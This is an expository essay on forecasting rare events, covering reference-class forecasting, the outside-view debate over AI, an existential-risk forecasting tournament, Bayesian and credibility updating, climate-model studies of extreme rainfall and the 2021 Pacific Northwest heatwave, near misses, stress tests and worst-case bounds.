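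Some evidence suggests that people do use their experience. Thomas found in a doctoral thesis that people estimated how long a task would take more accurately if they had already done all or much of it. People may find it harder to explain away their experience with the same task than the fact that they once finished a different essay late.

### An hour of training

Larger experiments have tested whether training makes people better forecasters. From 2011 to 2015, US intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments in which university teams forecast political and economic events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to training and others to a control group. The training, known by the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, taught people to use comparison classes (the C in the acronym), also called reference classes. Trainees also learned to average estimates from models,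 polls and experts, extrapolate trends, update their forecasts, and watch for overconfidence and the habit of noticing only evidence that supports their view.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. That is a good result for so little training, though the gain is small in absolute terms. If a forecaster gives 70 percent to every outcome that later happens, the squared error is 0.09 each time, and reducing it by a tenth would mean raising the forecast to only about 71.5 percent.

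Because the assignment was random, the training probably caused the gain. But everyone in the trained group received the whole package, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from base rates. Chang and colleagues left that question to later research. Other forecasters were trained to develop scenarios by questioning assumptions, identifying what drives events, and considering best and worst cases. According to *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes, scenario training and probability training each improved accuracy by around 10 percent. If that is right, a more disciplined inside view helped about as much as a package that included the outside view.

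Training was also only one reason for the project's success. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists four others: finding talented forecasters, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and combining forecasts with better algorithms. Members of the elite teams became known as superforecasters.

### Adding an uplift to a budget

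Builders of railways and bridges can apply the outside view without retraining anyone. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by PMI, a professional body for project managers, describes reference-class forecasting, the procedure that Kahneman and Lovallo proposed. The planner collects similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their costs or durations, and decides where the new project falls in it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, simplified this by comparing the predicted and actual costs of many projects and calculating an uplift, a percentage to add to any new estimate.

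In 2004, Flyvbjerg examined cost overruns on 46 rail projects for the UK Department for Transport. Half had exceeded their budgets by more than 40 percent, and a fifth by more than 57 percent. Planners of a tram line in Edinburgh had a basic estimate of £255 million and had added £64 million for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. Adding 40 percent to the basic estimate instead gives £357 million, which should be enough half the time if the tram line is a typical rail project. Adding 57 percent gives £400 million, which should be enough four times out of five.

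In 2014, Edinburgh opened one tram line, combining parts of two planned ones, for £776 million. This isn't a clean test, because inflation and the different route account for some of the difference, and one project in five should exceed the higher budget anyway. But the 57 percent figure depends on about nine of the worst projects in the class, and the record provides little evidence of how much larger overruns could be.

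Batselier and Vanhoucke made a broader check in 2016, using data from real projects. Reference-class forecasts of both cost and duration were more accurate than forecasts from simulations of the project plan or from the progress of the work so far. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute the size of Flyvbjerg's uplifts. They argue that he makes overruns look larger by measuring them from early estimates, before the design is settled. This matters less if planners apply the uplift to an equally early estimate, but applying it to a later one would add too much.

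Uplifts are also open to manipulation. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large projects may deliberately underestimate costs to win approval. A promoter who knows that officials will add 57 percent can lower the tram's basic estimate by a fifth, to £204 million, so that the uplift only brings the total back to the original budget of £320 million.

### Choosing the past cases

All of these methods need a reference class, and an event belongs to many classes. For example, someone estimating in January 1981 the chance that Ronald Reagan would die in office could have grouped him with other 69-year-olds or with other incoming presidents of the United States.

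| Reference class | Died in office | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier presidents | 8 of 38 | 21% |
| Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| Presidents who first took office at 65 or older | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Winners of elections in years ending in zero | 7 of 9 | 78% |

Each of the first three classes is defensible. Including all presidents gives the most data, recent presidents had modern medicine and security, and age affects the risk of death. The fourth class is a coincidence, but we know that only because we can't think of any way the date of an election could kill a president. Choosing a reference class therefore takes some causal knowledge, even for someone who wants to rely on the record alone. Reagan was shot in March 1981 but survived and served two terms. His survival doesn't show which base rate was best, since none of the four ruled it out.

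Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects other accounts of probability as well as those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a reasonable degree of belief still has to decide which facts about Reagan the belief should depend on. Hájek's answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Reagan then has one chance of dying given that he is a president and another given that he is a president of 69, and there may be no fact about his chance apart from such conditions. This may resolve the philosophical problem, but an insurer still needs a single probability to set a premium.

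Narrower reference classes resemble the case more closely but contain fewer examples. Even a class that looks ideal can produce inaccurate predictions. The students who did the computer tutorial remembered finishing similar assignments an average of 1.3 days before the deadline. If they had relied on that, those with a one-week deadline would have predicted 5.7 days and those with a two-week deadline 12.7 days, but they took 4.3 and 9.1 days. Buehler and colleagues don't know why the tutorial went faster than the work the students remembered.

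### Whether "outside view" names one method

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson used the outside view to forecast the effects of advanced AI. He treated the arrival of farming and industry as earlier cases in which economic growth sped up enormously. If another change followed the same pattern, the world economy would go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling within weeks or months. Hanson trusted this comparison more than detailed arguments about how AI would work, because people are easily misled by plausible details.

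Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, disagreed. He accepted the outside view for ordinary projects, and *Planning Fallacy* advises people to ask how long broadly similar projects took and to ignore what seems special about their own. But he thought this worked because a new textbook resembles past textbooks about as closely as they resemble each other, and he denied that an AI able to improve itself would resemble a farm or a factory that closely. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) objects to people using the phrase to end a debate. He wrote that only something like repeated experiments bearing directly on the question would justify doing so.

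Hanson's warning about plausible details fits the planning experiments. But his base rate comes from two cases, thousands of years apart, and other people could choose different ones. Comparing AI with the arrival of humans among other animals would give a more alarming forecast, and comparing it with electricity or the internet would give a milder one. The experiments on students support neither Hanson's forecast nor Yudkowsky's, because they concern tasks with many close precedents.

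Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was once enthusiastic about the distinction. *Taboo "Outside View"* opens with someone's claim that any attempt to understand an AI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities) has to use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo calls this "exactly backwards", since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. He complains that people now use the term for extrapolating a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias, or just distrusting strange conclusions. He would rather they named the method they mean.

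Kokotajlo's advice is sound, because these methods can give contradictory answers. Suppose an AI system's score on a test has risen from 10 to 20 to 30 percent in three years. The average of past scores predicts 20 percent for next year, while a trend line predicts 40 percent. Experts might give any figure, and a person who distrusts strange conclusions might expect no change. Good results from one of these methods, such as Flyvbjerg's for railways, are therefore not evidence for the others.

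### A tournament about human extinction

No reference class contains a case of human extinction, so forecasters who estimate its probability have to rely heavily on the inside view. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The median estimates for 2100 come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

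| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The two groups agreed only about natural causes. Karger suggests that this is because there is a usable record of such events. Geological evidence of how often large asteroids strike gives both groups the same starting point, though their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Our species' survival alone isn't enough to support so low a forecast. By the rule of three, about 300,000 years without extinction are compatible with a risk of up to 0.08 percent by 2100, about 20 times the forecast, and nobody would be alive to consult a record that ended in extinction.

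The groups had no such starting point for AI. According to Karger, the more worried forecasters expected faster progress, thought it would be harder to make AI systems act in line with human values, and expected people to deploy the systems anyway. The less worried ones thought that engineers would solve that problem, that progress would slow, or that governments would restrict dangerous systems. Some of them pointed out that killing people in every remote settlement would be extremely difficult. Some also pointed out that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed, an argument that uses a base rate for predictions about AI rather than for AI itself.

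The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about technology than about its consequences. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3 percent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side persuaded the other much, even though participants were paid for persuasive arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody would find out for decades who was wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried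 the others were.

These medians also come from an unrepresentative sample of experts. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People are also poor at expressing very small probabilities. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction at 5 percent when answering in percentages, but at about 1 in 15 million when answering in odds with different examples to guide them. An employee of the institute expected the change in format and examples to affect the tournament's participants less, as they had more experience with the subject or with probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

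Karger and his colleagues later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood one another's arguments but had barely converged. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring their views closer. The answer to the best question they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point, on average.

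### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
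|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The product of the four probabilities in each column is about 65 times larger for the experts. That would be strong evidence that they understood AI better if the four outcomes were independent. But rapid progress in language models drove all four, so together they provide little more evidence than a single surprise would.

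Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

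The no-change rule would have failed badly on AI. As of 2022, no AI system had won gold at the Olympiad, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have expected that to continue. The record was accurate, but the process behind it was changing quickly. A forecaster needed evidence about causes to see this, such as the fairly regular improvement of larger models trained on more data. Forecasters who expected this improvement to stop were wrong, at least over the next three years.

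Expecting faster change everywhere would not have worked either. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On both questions, the experts expected more progress and were further off. There were also promising causal stories about green technology in 2022, so having such a story did not guarantee a better forecast.

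The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and how high they estimated long-run risk to be. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because someone can be good at predicting test scores without being good at predicting how governments will respond to a dangerous technology 50 years later.

The misses do bear on timing. When the 22 people in the later study considered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, the worried group gave a probability of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent, so much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come. A sceptic who learns that AI is advancing faster than expected has a reason to expect that danger sooner. But in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1 percent for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI able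 to replace human labour arrives by 2070, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. The experts' estimate on the same assumption was 6 percent, so the two groups would still have differed by a factor of six even if they had agreed completely about the speed of progress.

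## Methods that combine the record with a model

Bayesian updating starts from a model's estimate and adjusts it as observations come in. For the yearly chance of one kind of event, it provides a rule for how much the observations should change the estimate. The forecasters in the extinction tournament had no agreed rule for how much a few surprises about AI should change their long-run estimates. Filtered historical simulation, which rescales past price changes with a volatility model, and NASA's corrections for unknown causes also combine the record with a model.

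### Updating an estimated rate

Suppose the engineers at the river town's dam use a fault tree to calculate that a gate will fail and flood the town once in 1,000 years on average. The dam has stood for 50 years, and a gate has failed this way once. The yearly chance estimated from the record alone is 1 in 50.

To combine the two estimates, the council has to decide how many years of data the model is worth. If it is worth 500 years, the council acts as if it had watched the dam for 500 years and seen half a failure. Adding the real record gives 1.5 failures in 550 years, or about 1 in 370. If the model is worth 5,000 years, the total is 6 failures in 5,050 years, or about 1 in 840.

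If the model's estimate is given the same weight as a record of a failures in b years, and the actual record contains k failures in n years, the updated estimate is (a + k)/(b + n). This formula assumes that failures happen independently at a constant rate, and that a gamma distribution describes the council's beliefs about that rate. Years without a failure change the estimate much less than a failure does. If the model's estimate of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 500 years, 50 years without a failure would lower it only to 1 in 1,100.

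The weight expresses the council's trust in the model as a number. With a weight of 5,000 years, the standard deviation of the council's beliefs about the true rate is 45 percent of the model's estimate, and the council gives a chance of less than one in a million that the true rate is at least five times the estimate. With a weight of 500 years, that chance is 2.5 percent. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that a careful PRA before the Challenger accident would have underestimated the risk by about a factor of five, so a weight of 5,000 years would be hard to defend for a similar model. The council still needs validation to choose the weight.

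Actuaries have long used a similar formula, called credibility weighting, to set premiums:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × outside estimate, with Z = n/(n + K).

If K is 500 years, the dam's own record gets a weight of 50/550, or 9 percent, and the result is again 1 in 370. The difference is that insurers can often calculate K from data. In the standard method, K is the average year-to-year variance of one customer's claims divided by the variance of the true rates across customers. Suppose drivers average 0.1 accidents a year and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05. If accidents are random, K is 0.1/0.05², or 40 years. If a driver has two accidents in ten years, that record gets a weight of 20 percent and the estimated rate is 0.12, much closer to the average than to the driver's own rate of 0.2.

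A regulator with fault trees and failure counts for several hundred dams could do the same by measuring how widely the true failure rates scatter around the calculated ones, but a council with one dam has to guess this spread. The updated estimate will also be wrong if the dam has changed over the 50 years, or if the engineers used the one failure to tune the fault tree, because the council would then count that failure twice.

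### Simulating winters that never happened

Weather models can simulate extreme events that the record lacks. In January 2014, south-east England had 205 millimetres of rain, 30 percent more than in any earlier January for over a century. Flooding in the Thames valley cost more than £1 billion to clean up. *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues, 2017) examines whether anyone could have anticipated the rainfall.

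Researchers used forecasts that the UK's Met Office had rerun for past years with a global climate model. Each run started from the observed state of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice in one of 35 years, with 40 runs for each of two start dates a year. Because weather is chaotic, the runs soon diverged, and each produced a winter that could have happened but did not. This gave 22,400 simulated winter months, compared with 210 observed ones.

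In the simulations, the chance that at least one month from October to March would break its rainfall record in south-east England was 7 percent each winter. The chance of a record in at least one of four regions of England was 34 percent. These figures are less surprising given the length of the record alone. In a stable climate, any month has a 1-in-36 chance of beating the previous 35 years, so the chance of at least one record in six months is about 16 percent.

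The simulations are more useful for estimating how wet a rare month could be. An analyst with only 35 winters of data could not rule out a 1 percent yearly chance of 234 millimetres in a month. In the full set of simulations, that chance was about 0.05 percent, and the 1-in-100-year amount was 205 to 210 millimetres.

These estimates are useful only if the simulated climate matches the real one. Thompson and colleagues drew thousands of random series from the simulations, each as long as the observed record. For each series, they calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how much of the variation comes from extremes). The model passed in a region if all four observed values fell within the middle 95 percent of the simulated ones, which happened in four of six regions. The two failures were in the hilly west, and the model can't fully represent how hills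 increase rainfall.

This test is sensible but weak for the tail, because kurtosis varies so much between 35-year samples that only a large error would show up. If the model lacks a process that matters only in the worst storms, it could pass the test and still give the wrong chance of those storms, however many winters it simulates. Thompson and colleagues warn that results from a single model may be overconfident. They also assumed that the climate was stationary over the period.

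### The 2021 heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, 4.6°C above the previous Canadian record, and the province had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged temperatures over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. This average reached 39.7°C on the hottest day, compared with a previous high of 34.0°C since 1950.

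Researchers fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the temperature of each year's hottest day and let it shift upwards with global warming. The result depended on how they treated 2021.

| Treatment of 2021 | Fitted shape | Return period of 39.7°C |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | about −0.4 | Infinite, because the upper limit was 35.5°C |
| Left out, but with the upper limit required to be above 39.7°C | about −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
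| Included | −0.5 to 0.0 | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

Most of the difference comes from the shape parameter. If the scale is 1.6°C, a shape of −0.4 puts the upper limit 4°C above the location parameter, and a shape of −0.2 puts it 8°C above. The first fit described the years up to 2020 very well, but its upper limit was below the temperature the heatwave then reached. Philip and colleagues found none of the three fits fully satisfying and chose the last. They also considered that feedbacks might have made this heatwave a different kind of event from earlier ones, in which case none of the fits would be valid.

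McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, tested this kind of fit in a simulated climate, where they knew extreme heat was possible. They used 50 runs of a climate model, each covering 171 years up to 2020, and found 351 places with temperature statistics like those of the Pacific Northwest and at least one enormous heatwave. At each place, they fitted the curve to 71 years without that heatwave. In 64 percent of places, the curve gave the heatwave a probability of zero, although it had passed a standard test of fit in all but one. A good fit to 71 years of data is therefore poor evidence that temperatures cannot exceed the curve's upper limit.

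*The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature* (Zeder, 2023) also used simulations and found that short records make extreme heatwaves look rarer than they are. When a heatwave prompts a study, including it in the data tends to make such heat look too common, and leaving it out tends to make it look too rare. *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?* (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer, 2023) reports that Bayesian estimation removes part of the bias that short records cause.

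In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) tried to improve estimates based on the record, using data from 438 weather stations from 1950 to 2020. When they fitted a curve to each station's data separately and allowed only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperature was above the estimated maximum at 38 percent of stations. This fell to 28 percent when they added drought, El Niño and urban growth, to about 10 percent when they also required nearby stations to have similar curves, and to 3.4 percent when they also allowed for heatwaves that strike many stations at once.

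This shows that much of the heatwave's apparent impossibility came from treating each station in isolation. But Zhang and colleagues developed their model after the heatwave and calculated the limits with drought and ocean data from summer 2021, which a planner in 2020 would not have had. Some of the new limits were also extremely high, and the fact that no temperature exceeded a limit is not evidence that the model gives the right probabilities for temperatures below it.

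*When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits a generalised Pareto distribution to Portland's temperatures. It finds a heavy tail, with a return period of 300 to 1,000 years for the 46.7°C reached there. Researchers working with records from the same region therefore disagree about whether the tail has an upper limit.

The simulations showed that such heat was physically possible but suggested it was rare. McKinnon and Simpson estimated that the most extreme local temperatures, compared with what is normal for the place and season, would occur about once in 100,000 years. They considered "bad luck" the most likely explanation, since scientists studied this heatwave only because it was so extreme. Philip and colleagues estimated that the world's land has room for about 60 independent heatwaves of this size, so a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave should strike somewhere about every 15 years.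 By the same reasoning, a 1-in-100,000-year heatwave would strike somewhere about every 1,700 years. The two studies measured the heat differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, a few more heatwaves like this one would be strong evidence that the climate model underestimates how often they occur.

### Making simulated heatwaves worse

Simulating 100,000 years of weather would take a great deal of computing, so Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, concentrated on the weeks most likely to produce extreme heat. They first simulated 930 years and found no heatwave that matched the one in 2021, after allowing for the season and for the model's slightly excessive variability. They then took five of the hottest simulated heatwaves and reran the model from starting points between five days and about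 three weeks earlier. They ran it at least 100 times from each starting point, making tiny random changes to the atmosphere each time.

The hottest reruns exceeded the original heatwaves by 1.1 to 4.5°C, and in four of the five cases they also exceeded the 2021 heatwave. For one of the five, starting the reruns about 12 days ahead worked best. Reruns started less than a week ahead stayed so close together that they barely exceeded the original peak, if at all, and most of those started more than two weeks ahead fell short of it. Fischer and colleagues conclude that scientists could have foreseen the possibility of such heat years earlier, although the team ran this test afterwards and with only one model. They also found that five-day heatwaves 6 to 7°C hotter than any on record may be possible around Chicago.

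More recent work searches for extremes in other ways. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses a model that lets researchers calculate which small change to the starting conditions would make a heatwave hotter, instead of making random changes. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) generates ensembles of 1,000 runs from an event's final state. It describes the ingredients of the 2021 heatwave as similar to those of earlier heatwaves but exceptionally strong. These searches can find a worse heatwave with far fewer runs, but the share of runs that reach a given temperature is no longer the probability of reaching it. Researchers who deliberately choose the most dangerous starting conditions need a separate estimate of how often those conditions occur.

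AI weather models need so little computing power that researchers can also run many more simulations. For *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) made 7,424 forecasts starting from each day of that summer and examined the temperatures predicted about ten days ahead. About 5.8 percent of observed temperatures over land fell outside the range of the European Centre's 50 physics-based forecasts, but only 0.6 percent fell outside the range of the AI forecasts. Over 30 percent of the world's land, the AI model also produced temperatures above the upper limit that the researchers estimated by applying extreme value theory to the 50 physics-based forecasts.

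A larger ensemble covers more outcomes even if it contains no better information, so the fall to 0.6 percent has to be judged against the ensemble's size. If reality behaved like one more run, it would fall outside the range of 50 runs about 4 percent of the time and outside the range of 7,424 runs about 0.03 percent of the time. The AI ensemble therefore missed far more often than a perfect ensemble of its size would. It also receives no direct information about soil moisture, which affects how hot a heatwave becomes. The hotter outcomes it produced could be real possibilities that the smaller ensemble missed or errors in the AI model, and one summer of observations isn't enough to tell which.

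### Near misses

*Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) describes a method for studying how past events could have turned out worse. For each event in the record, including those that did no damage, an analyst lists the small changes that could have led to a larger loss and gives each one a probability. The alternative outcomes come from a model.

In Woo's example, the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat had gone without an eruption from 1630 to 1995, which suggests a yearly chance of roughly 0.3 percent. But it had shown serious unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which Woo suggests treating as failed eruptions. He multiplies the frequency of unrest by the chance that unrest leads to an eruption, which raises the estimate to about 1 percent a year. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

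With three periods of unrest in a century, a yearly chance of 1 percent means that about one period in three leads to an eruption. If the true share were one in ten, the yearly chance would be 0.3 percent, the same as the estimate from the eruption record alone. The near misses therefore improve the estimate only if volcanologists can estimate that share, and Woo was writing after the eruption. He suggests calculating the share from a network of physical causes, such as the movement of magma, but that network would need to be validated like any other causal model.

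Forecasts made at the time avoid hindsight, but they can also mislead. In 2004, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25 percent chance of staying on course for New Orleans, but it turned away. Adding up the highest such probability for every storm would overestimate the number of hits to expect. If a storm starts with a 5 percent chance of hitting the city and accurate forecasts change gradually as it moves, the highest forecast will average about 20 percent. An analyst should instead use forecasts from the same stage of every storm, including those that struck, since some of them could easily have missed. Giving near misses partial weight while counting every real disaster in full would exaggerate the risk.

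### Stress tests

A stress test avoids these probabilities by estimating only the effect of a specified scenario. The bank with $80 million of shares and $50 million of government bonds had a ten-day VaR of about $7 million. If shares fell by 40 percent and bonds by 10 percent, it would lose $32 million on the shares and $5 million on the bonds, or $37 million in total. If bonds rose by 10 percent instead, it would lose $27 million.

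The bank can take the size of the fall in shares from a past crisis, but it may need to imagine a fall in bonds that its recent record does not contain. If it questions its basic assumptions, as deRitis advises, it might suppose that markets that usually move in opposite directions fall together. He warns against then softening the scenario by assuming that the bank would react quickly. He also advises banks to include how customers and regulators might behave in a panic, and to ask whether staff could keep essential services running as well as whether the bank had enough capital.

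A reverse stress test starts with a loss and looks for events that could cause it. If the bank would fail after losing $25 million, its managers look for combinations of market falls that would lose that much, such as a 25 percent fall in shares with a 10 percent fall in bonds. Woo suggests doing this for insurers by altering past disasters until they produce the chosen loss. Officials in Chicago could use the boosted heatwaves in a similar way, to check whether hospitals and the power grid would cope with five days of such heat. They would not need to agree first on how likely that heat is.

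Stress tests still depend on a model, because someone has to calculate how the scenario would affect the bank. For instance, the calculation assumes that the bank keeps its holdings, and would be wrong if the bank had to sell them quickly to raise cash. A bank can also pass every test and then fail in a scenario that nobody tested. Without a probability for each scenario, managers who find a weakness can't work out how much it is worth spending to remove it.

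### Worst-case bounds

The worst-case method that Lam and Mottet applied to fire insurance assumes only that the tail of the probability density is convex, and needs no fitted curve or causal model. It uses three quantities estimated from the data at the threshold where the tail begins, namely the probability of exceeding the threshold, the height of the density and its slope. Lam and Mottet proved that, given these quantities, a tail made of at most three straight line segments either gives the worst case or comes arbitrarily close to it. This tail either ends at a finite value or extends towards infinity while becoming ever thinner.

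Suppose the river town has a 10 percent chance each year of a flood above 20,000 cubic feet per second, and that the probability density at that flow has the same height and slope as an exponential tail with a scale of 3,000. If the whole tail is exponential, the yearly chance of a flood above 35,000 is about 1 in 1,500. The worst convex tail drops as steeply as it can, which puts half of the 10 percent between 20,000 and 23,000, and spreads the other half over enormous flows. The upper bound on the yearly chance of a flood above 35,000 is therefore 5 percent, or 1 in 20, and the bound is the same for a flood ten times as large.

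That bound is useless for designing a levee. The method works better for a contract with a maximum payment, like the fire insurance, because the insurer pays nothing more for losses beyond the maximum. Without a maximum, the worst-case average loss would be infinite. The bound can also be too low if the three numbers are wrong or the density is not convex. For example, an embankment that fails only in large floods could add a bump to the density.

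Information about causes can tighten the bound. If a model of the river basin showed that no flood could exceed 60,000 cubic feet per second, the bound for a flood above 35,000 would fall from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent. The council would then depend on the model for a flood much larger than any used to test it.
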